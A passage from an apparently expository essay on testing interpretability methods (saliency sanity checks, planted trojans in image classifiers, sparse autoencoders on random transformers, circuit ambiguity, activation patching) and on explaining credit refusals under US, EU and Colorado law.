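- In the last, two small photographs appeared together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The network got about 77% right.

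Plain and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks. For the pair of photographs, the trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both pictures.

The only evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but they refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps never depend on the weights. An auditor who gets the same bone-age map from a trained and a random network still can't use it to find out what training changed, even if the method would work on a different task.

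Whether a method passes this test also depends on the model's architecture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four methods to three networks that locate objects in photographs, and judged by eye how much the maps changed when the weights were randomised. All four methods got the same high score on one detector, EfficientDet-D0, while guided backpropagation did badly on another, Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and gives the plain gradient. BERT and GPT-2 also use a smooth function in place of the ReLU, so the failures on image networks don't necessarily apply to them.

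### Objections to the measurement

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised both the similarity measure and the order of randomisation. For each pair of matching patches $A$ and $B$ in two maps, SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the patches' average scores and is never more than 1. The other compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

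Here $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero, so this factor and the whole product are close to zero, which the test treats as an excellent result. A random-number generator therefore passes the test and an edge detector fails it, although neither depends on the model. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, so part of their good score may come from the noise.

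The order matters because randomising from the output down leaves the early layers trained for most of the test. Those layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and hardly at all to others. Suppose random weights combine ten strong activations with ten weak ones, each a tenth as large. If the strong ones make a positive total contribution, a theorem in the paper implies that the weak ones' total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep highlighting many of the same regions.

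Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer of ResNet-34, which has them, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. The network had changed only in part, so an accurate map would not have changed completely. The same should apply to transformers, because each layer adds to the residual stream and randomising one leaves earlier layers' contributions in place.

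They also compared the methods by blurring the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The networks' confidence fell much more when the regions were chosen by guided backpropagation or LRP than when they were chosen by the gradient or IG. This nearly reversed the ranking from the randomisation test. I don't think it vindicates guided backpropagation, because blurring the outline of the only object in a photograph would make almost any classifier less confident. Running an edge detector through the same test would help to check this.

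### Revised tests

Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest randomising from the input upwards may be more informative, since it destroys the strong early activations first.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two modified tests. The Smooth version reduces the effect of noise by sampling. The Efficient version drops the similarity measure altogether and randomises the entire network at once. As *REPEAT* (2024) explains, a random network's maps should be disordered, while a trained network's should be more focused. The score is the relative rise in disorder:

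$$\frac{\xi(\text{random})-\xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

Here $\xi$ is the entropy of the scores in a map, which is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread out. Suppose 90% of pixels in the trained network's map score near zero and 10% score high, which gives an entropy of about 0.33. If the random network's scores spread evenly over ten levels, their entropy is 2.30 and the result is $(2.30 - 0.33)/0.33$, or about 6. An edge detector gets exactly 0 because its map doesn't depend on the network.

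The Efficient test has its own bias, because it gives higher scores to methods whose maps are tidy before the model is randomised. A method can also score badly even though it depends completely on the weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a method whose maps went almost blank when any layer of VGG-19 was randomised. A blank map has zero entropy, so the test would give this method a negative score unless the software first rescaled the map.

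Recent studies use both old and new versions of the randomisation test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of satellite and aerial image classifiers, combines the Efficient test with a random-logit test. The random-logit test compares the map for the predicted class with the map for another class, and the two should differ. The test can mislead if the same class dominates both explanations, because the maps will then look alike for a legitimate reason.

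*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) still uses the layer-by-layer test. Randomising layers from the top down produced maps whose correlations with the original were between −0.10 and 0.28, a clear pass. But randomising the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. The method may have ignored that layer, or the layer may have had little effect on the output. Measuring how much the output changed would help to distinguish these explanations and should be a routine part of the test.

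Kamp and colleagues (2025) ran a test on transformers much like the shuffled-label check, using random text and random labels. It revealed the position biases described in the section on film reviews.

### What a pass and a fail establish

If a saliency map stays the same when the network's weights are randomised, it contains no information about what the network learned, so it can't reveal a learned mechanism. This conclusion holds only for the network and images tested. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that failing the test doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to weights in general, because the architecture alone may be enough to produce a plausible map for some combinations of method and task.

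Passing the randomisation test establishes less than failing it, since even noise can pass. A map that depends on the weights may still misdescribe the mechanism. IG would pass on the networks that add three numbers, because random weights would change its scores, but those scores don't show whether a network first computes $x+y$ or $y+z$. The plain gradient passes on Inception v3, but it gives both smoke detectors a score of 0 when both have fired.

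A saliency map should not change every time the weights do. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes many weights but not the function the network computes, so implementation invariance requires the map to stay the same. The randomisation test works because randomising the weights normally changes that function. Mechanism discovery needs the same kind of control, and researchers have since run it on SAEs and circuits, as the next section describes.

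### Finding a planted fault

A more demanding check is whether a map helps someone find a real fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained bone-age classifiers on X-rays in which a hospital tag appeared on every image from one age group. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the tag to other images made it predict that group more than 85% of the time, and as clean only if the figure was below 10%.

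The table gives average SSIM values for the bone-age task.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map and the tag's true location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model's map and the tag's true location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model uses it (first row), but they highlight it nearly as much when the model ignores it (second row), so a bright tag on a map is weak evidence of a shortcut. When the planted cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

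The last row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. The numbers for three of the methods don't clearly support this, because the paper describes values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. The two models' maps did differ, but separately trained networks can differ for many reasons, and an engineer with a suspect model rarely has a clean copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

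A study with 200 participants gives stronger support for the pessimistic view. Participants rated how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a faulty model, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants knew that there might be a spurious cue. Only the group that knew about possible spurious cues and used TCAV clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user chose in advance.

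In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted stronger faults, called trojans, which make a network give a chosen wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. They pasted a smiley into one in 3,000 training images and relabelled those images "bullfrog". Adding the smiley to a new image then made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

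They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images that contained such patches, using two networks, and correlated each map with the patch's true position. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Gradient saliency, LIME and three other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but IG, KernelSHAP and guided backpropagation did not. The measure is strict, since a map that marks only the smiley's eyes would score low but still lead an engineer to the cause. But trojans create unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

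Occlusion covers one region at a time and records how the output changes, so it is a form of ablation. It works well here because covering the smiley removes the trigger. It could fail if the image had two smileys, just as removing one detector at a time fails for the two smoke detectors.

All these methods need an image that already contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that synthesise or search for images to provoke a given answer, and asked 1,000 people to pick the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50% overall. Images made to excite the output neuron helped more than images made to excite the internal neurons most closely linked to the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across many neurons, and that single neurons also respond to many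 unrelated things.

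## Circuits and features found in untrained networks

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a method for discovering learned mechanisms should find none in it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In many settings, features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones on a standard measure of interpretability. Interchange interventions have failed a similar check.

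### Readable features without training

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The third was the model before its first training step. As a negative control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

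To score a feature, a larger language model read texts on which the feature was active and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in more texts were the ones on which the feature was active. Trained and random models often had similar scores, especially the larger ones, while the negative control stayed near chance.

In a fully random version of the largest model, one feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". This is probably because a random network still responds to the same token in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that token. Heap and colleagues accept that such a feature may correctly describe what the random network does, which is mostly to pass on the structure of its input, but crediting the feature to training would be a mistake.

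One measure did separate the models. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

is 0 for a feature that responds only to "Stark" and 3 for one that responds equally to eight tokens. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it tended to stay low. High entropy is not enough, because the negative control had it too, with features that nobody could describe. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

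In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but froze part of the SAE at random values and trained the rest. The frozen part was either the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move, but only within a fixed angle of their random starting points. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, and its two columns come from different SAE designs. The editing score measures how well swapping features changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

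| What stays random | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder, with limited movement | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the closest matches come from the baseline whose decoder could move during training. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point $w_0$. If a useful direction $t$ is at right angles to $w_0$, then $0.8w_0+0.6t$ satisfies this limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with $t$, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This SAE could therefore learn a great deal, so its good scores are weak evidence that random features do as well as learned ones.

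The fully frozen versions are a better control, and they did clearly worse than the full SAE on reconstruction and editing. They came closer on a test that uses the single best feature to recognise a concept, such as a text's language. The frozen decoder matched the full SAE at 0.70 and the frozen encoder reached 0.65, against 0.50 for guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

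### Thousands of circuits for one function

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a circuit search has a single right answer. They used networks small enough to test every possibility. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR without error. On average, they found 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They also started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

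As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Large networks can't be searched exhaustively, but the last layers of a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

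These totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. In one network that Méloux and colleagues list in full, two of the matching formulas are

$$\neg(A\wedge B)\wedge(A\vee B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A\wedge B)\vee\neg(A\vee B)\big)$$

where $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ "and" and $\vee$ "or". Both formulas fit the same two neurons, and differ only in which activation counts as 1 and which as 0. Other differences are real. In the same network, either of two neurons can serve as $A\vee B$.

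Many readings also differ only in situations that never arise. One circuit in that network has 24 readings, and two of them disagree only about the output neuron. That neuron receives $u$, which is 1 if the network's inputs are equal, and $v$, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The two readings differ only when $u$ and $v$ are both 0, which cannot happen because $v$ is 1 whenever the inputs are unequal.

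| Inputs | u | v | Reading 1: not u | Reading 2: v and not u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No input produces the last row, so ordinary runs of the network can't show which reading is right. An experimenter can produce that row by running the network on $(1,1)$ and copying in $u$ from a run on $(0,1)$, and the output then shows which reading is right. Part of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found therefore comes from a shortage of experiments, and more interventions would reduce it.

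### Patching along a direction

Large networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping one neuron at a time can miss it. Researchers can instead patch along a direction $v$ in the space of activations:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v^\top a' - v^\top a)\,v$$

Here $a$ is the activation on the original input, $a'$ is the activation on the source input and $v$ has length 1. The patch replaces the part of $a$ that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part of $a'$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction $v$ for which patching has the effect expected if the model implemented a proposed algorithm.

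That flexibility can produce a match with an algorithm the network doesn't use. Suppose we patch the input layer of the network from the second section, which computes $x+(y+z)$, along the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. With the input $(1,2,3)$ and the source $(7,5,6)$, the patch adds 4.5 to both $x$ and $y$, giving $(5.5,\,6.5,\,3)$. The network then returns 15, as a network that computes $(x+y)+z$ would after a swap of $x+y$. The same holds for every pair of inputs, so the claim that this layer represents $x+y$ has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. But the network never computes $x+y$. The sum comes from the choice of $v$, because projecting an input onto $v$ gives $(x+y)/\sqrt2$.

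*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result. The experimenter may transform a layer's activations with any invertible map, swap part of the result and transform it back. With no limit on the map's complexity, this procedure can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that the network solves the task and that the set of inputs is countable. At every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and for each possible output there must be activations that can produce it. The network also needs enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

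The activations then identify the input, so they contain enough information for the map to compute what the algorithm would do. The map can carry out the swap itself and output an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used the name task described earlier (indirect object identification, or IOI) and an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, the match was almost perfect on held-out examples, even for Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler task, which asks whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, the match exceeded 80% in random networks. But for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, the match on this simpler task stayed at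 about 50%, even in trained networks.

Linear maps gave a more useful result on the name task. They came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance. Restricting the test to linear maps therefore restores some of its value, but only if the network stores its variables linearly, an assumption the test does not check.

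Even one linear direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x), \qquad \text{output}=2h_2+h_3$$

The network returns its input $x$ through the unit $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds $x$ but does not affect the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0. With an input of 1 and a source of 5, patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone does not change the output. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ adds 2 to both, so $h$ becomes $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes 5. The patch uses the difference between the two runs in the disconnected unit $h_1$ to activate the dormant unit $h_2$, although it appears to have found where the network stores $x$.

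This can easily happen in a transformer's MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the name-order signal in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with 100% meaning that the preference was eliminated.

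| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that later layers can read | 13.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% |

It is suspicious that one direction has a large effect when the layer containing it has almost none. The third row confirms this suspicion, because most of the effect disappears once the patch no longer uses the disconnected part. For a direction in the residual stream, a similar correction reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and Makelov and colleagues believe that direction does carry the signal. An auditor can run the same comparison on any direction in an MLP layer.

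### Four kinds of failure

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had deliberately not corrected for running thousands of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the experiment as an analogy for analysing random networks. It distinguishes four kinds of failure, and the earlier sections contain an example of each.

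| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Sampling or arbitrary settings distort the result | KernelSHAP scores for disconnected pixels |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen form fits badly | With equal weights, LIME's linear rule is off by 0.25 on all four inputs to the smoke alarm |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | A circuit with either detector reproduces the alarm at (1,1) |
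| Mismatch with the claim | The method measures something other than what the claim is about | SHAP scores for a probe, presented as what GPT-2 relies on |

More data or better statistics can reduce estimation error but can't resolve non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the deeper problem and traces to two sources. The first is underspecification, which means that the data a method uses are compatible with many explanations. It mainly affects attribution, probes and SAEs. The second is overdetermination, which means that the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation, circuit discovery and interchange interventions. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, such as only linear maps, and can reduce overdetermination by trying more kinds of intervention.

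A small network illustrates overdetermination. Two units, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input $X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a circuit only has to reproduce the output, then $A$ alone, $B$ alone and both together all work perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between $A$ alone and $B$ alone. But if $X=0$ and an experimenter sets $A$ to 1, the network returns 1, while the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only $A$, which leaves the full circuit. The experimenter here knew which units to set, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding the right interventions in a large network is an open problem, since some redundant parts may become active only in certain contexts.

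The division between the two families isn't strict. Redundant inputs also make attribution misleading, as when removing one smoke detector doesn't change the alarm's output. The paper's evidence that attribution is underspecified, images that researchers altered to change the attribution map completely while keeping the output the same, is also weaker than it looks, because two inputs with the same output can have different correct scores. The alarm returns 1 at both $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but integrated gradients rightly gives the detectors 1 and 0 at the first input and 0.5 each at the second.

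### Testing a finding against random copies

An appendix to the paper turns the comparison with a random network into a statistical test:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or the correlation between attribution scores and the effects of interventions.
2. Compute the score for the trained model.
3. Make $B$ copies of the model with new random weights, and repeat the entire analysis on each, including any search or training.
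4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained model, and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of such copies}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 copies do as well, $p$ is $4/101$, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible $p$ is 0.048, so 20 are just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Comparing BERT with copies that have random weights, which isolates what training added, changed the result for probes. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because a word's identity reveals much about its part of speech, and that information survives a pass through random layers.

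The researchers kept Pythia-160M's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. A probe could then predict a place's location from its name with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 at the embeddings and about 0.38 after the random layers. Probes did significantly better on the trained model's last layers than on the random ones. So the model does learn something about geography beyond its embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

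Researchers can also randomise a single block to test whether a result depends on it, or use a partly trained checkpoint to study when a mechanism appeared. With any control, testing many layers or heads raises the chance of a false positive, as in the salmon study. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs $p$ to be at most $0.05/12$ for each layer, which takes at least 239 random copies.

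The result also depends on the score used. A random classifier may give almost every input the same answer, which a tiny circuit can reproduce perfectly. If the score only compares a circuit with its own network, the random copies may therefore do as well as the trained model. A score based on the task avoids this, but then all 85 XOR circuits would probably pass, because few random networks compute XOR. The test can show that a finding depends on training, but it can't show which of several such findings is the right one.

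### Models with known contents

The opposite control is a system whose contents the researchers chose and therefore know. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and level of activity.

When all the directions were equally common, an SAE design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. With more realistic frequencies, where a few directions are common and most are rare, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. At these frequencies, the most common 7% of directions account for half of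 all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well and still miss rare directions, which may include the signs of rare behaviour an auditor is looking for.

In a similar experiment, Heap and colleagues recovered the directions almost perfectly with the right sparsity setting, but they had only 512 directions in 256 dimensions, or 2 per dimension instead of 32. A method's success on an easy artificial problem is therefore weak evidence that it works on a language model, where nobody knows how many directions there are per dimension.

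A compiler called Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the role of every part is known in advance. Compiled weights look little like trained ones, which limits how far the results apply to trained models. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers produced by a process closer to normal training. They were trained with a strict form of interchange intervention training that also keeps the parts outside the chosen circuit from affecting the output.

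That extra requirement matters for scoring a search method. Suppose the designers build a network with units $A$ and $B$, and a search returns only $A$. The search has missed half of the intended circuit's units, but the circuit it found reproduces every output. A low recovery score can therefore mean that the method failed or that the network contained more than one valid answer. Keeping outside parts inactive rules out rival circuits elsewhere in the network, but redundancy inside the intended circuit can still cause the problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that its method fully recovers the circuit of a toy model. This is encouraging, though Méloux and colleagues cite that phrase as a sign that researchers assume there is only one circuit to recover.

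Intervening inside a network does not by itself make an explanation better than a saliency map. If a fitted activation swap works equally well on a random network, it is as uninformative about training as a guided backpropagation map that barely changes when the weights are randomised. An intervention is stronger evidence if it works better on the trained network than on randomly initialised copies and the same method has found a known mechanism in a comparable model.

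### Useful explanations that are not unique

Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique or literally true as long as it works, as Wu and colleagues argued in their 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues. As Méloux and colleagues summarise that argument, a direction found by DAS still lets people predict and change the model's behaviour, so it remains useful even if it acts through a dormant route. Makelov and colleagues concede part of the point for their three-unit network. Rotating the axes of its hidden layer turns the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal, so whether a direction counts as illusory depends on the choice of axes. They add that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

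Méloux and colleagues also compare rival circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. The comparison fits circuits that differ only in how they label 0 and 1, but not the circuits with only $A$ or only $B$, because these predict different results when someone sets one of the units.

How much uniqueness matters therefore depends on what the user plans to do. An engineer who wants to push GPT-2 towards the wrong name can use the direction in the layer 8 MLP, which removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right one. But if the engineer wants to erase the name-order signal, and takes this result to mean that the layer stores it, the attempt would probably fail, because replacing all of the layer's activations made the preference slightly stronger.

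## Explaining a loan refusal

When several explanations fit a model equally well, a researcher can report them all, but a lender that refuses a loan has to choose among them because US law entitles the applicant to specific reasons. A lender that scores applications with machine learning can get those reasons from SHAP values, but these values depend on the baseline and on how the model treats correlated inputs.

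### From a score to the reasons

In this invented example, a lender gives points for four factors and approves any application that reaches 100. One applicant gets 85. To explain the refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points with the averages for applicants who only just passed and with the averages for all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Just passed | Difference | All applicants | Difference |
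|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | −4 | 40 | −20 |
| Debt relative to income | 15 | 27 | −12 | 29 | −14 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 20 | −8 | 22 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 38 | 30 | +8 | 34 | +4 |
| Total | 85 | 101 | −16 | 125 | −40 |

The score is a plain sum, so each difference is also the factor's exact interventional SHAP value with that group as the baseline. The lender drops missed payments, which counted in the applicant's favour, and sorts the rest. If it gives two reasons, they are debt and credit history under one baseline, and income and debt under the other.

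Both lists are acceptable. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the US rules on credit refusals, describes both comparisons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. It also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. A baseline of zeros, which is common with gradient methods, would compare the applicant with someone who has no income and no debt, and could easily produce a different list.

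The applicant can't work out from the SHAP values how to get approved. Raising the debt score to 27, the average for people who just passed, brings the total to only 97. The applicant would need 30 points for that factor, and the lender would have to rerun the model to find out how much debt the applicant would have to pay off to get them. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for models in general, SHAP values aren't a reliable way to answer this kind of question.

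The problem is worse for most machine-learning models, because they don't simply add up the effects of their inputs. Suppose another invented model starts at 110 points and takes off 20 if the applicant has a recent missed payment, a credit card near its limit, or both. An applicant with both gets 90 and is refused. Measured against an applicant with neither, each problem has a SHAP value of −10. But if the missed payment turns out to be a clerical error, correcting it leaves the score at 90 because, as in the smoke alarm example, either problem alone is enough to lose the 20 points. A letter listing both reasons would be accurate, but an applicant who fixed only one would be refused again.

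A lender with dozens of inputs also has to group them into reasons that people can understand, and the grouping can change which reason ranks first. If three measures of debt score −5 each and income scores −12, income has the most negative single score, but debt ranks first as a group with a total of −15.

### What a US lender has to disclose

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender either to give its reasons or to explain how the applicant can request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

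Under the commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor, though listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short". Regulation B therefore requires the lender to disclose which inputs counted, and attribution can identify them.

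Because the lender may cite only factors that were actually scored, interventional SHAP is a better choice than observational SHAP, which can credit an input the model ignores. A poor KernelSHAP estimate can also do this. The lender also has to explain the step that caused the refusal. If an automatic rule refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, the commentary requires the lender to disclose the bankruptcy. Correct SHAP values for a credit score that played no part in the refusal would still give the wrong reasons.

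The CFPB addressed complex models more directly in a 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, which told lenders not to use a model if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the bureau added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew the circular, along with a later one about its sample refusal forms and dozens of other documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but says the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

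The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, but that rule (2026) lists three other subjects: unintentional discrimination, discouraging applicants, and special credit programmes. The duty to give accurate reasons remains, so a lender that sends out unchecked SHAP values is probably still taking a legal risk, even if the bureau is less likely to enforce that duty.

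The circular also said that Congress wanted lenders to give reasons in order to discourage discrimination and to help people improve their credit or correct a mistake. A list of factors is fairly useful for correcting mistakes, since it shows people which records to check. It is less useful for improving their credit, as in the case of the applicant with the missed payment and the full credit card.

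### Rights in the EU and Colorado

In the leading EU case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), an Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and the case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

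The Court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a legal summary, reports that the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied in practice. A company that claims this would reveal trade secrets may still have to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the judgment treats neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every computational step as enough.

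This goes further than Regulation B, because the person must learn which of their data were used and how. The Court also indicated that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. SHAP values don't provide that, but running the model on altered data does. In the invented example with the 20-point deduction, the company could tell the applicant that removing either problem alone would still lead to refusal, but removing both would lead to approval.

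Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on an AI system can also ask the organisation using it, such as a bank, for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, but applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check that date against the amended Act.

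Colorado takes a simpler approach. From 1 January 2027, a bank will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). To comply, the bank needs a complete record of the inputs but no attribution method.

| Law | What the applicant can learn | How a lender could answer |
|---|---|---|
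| Regulation B | Which factors counted most | Interventional SHAP with a suitable baseline, or the scorecard itself |
| EU data protection law, as the CJEU reads it | How the company used their data, possibly including what would have changed the result | A plain description of the method, plus reruns on altered data |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A record of the decision process, plus attribution for the model's part |
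| Colorado's amended AI law | All the data that AI used | A log of the inputs |

None of these laws requires a lender to identify hidden units or circuits. Explaining "how the system works" here means describing its procedure in terms an applicant can follow. A list of attention heads would probably be no more useful to CK than the algorithm.

### Different methods, different reasons

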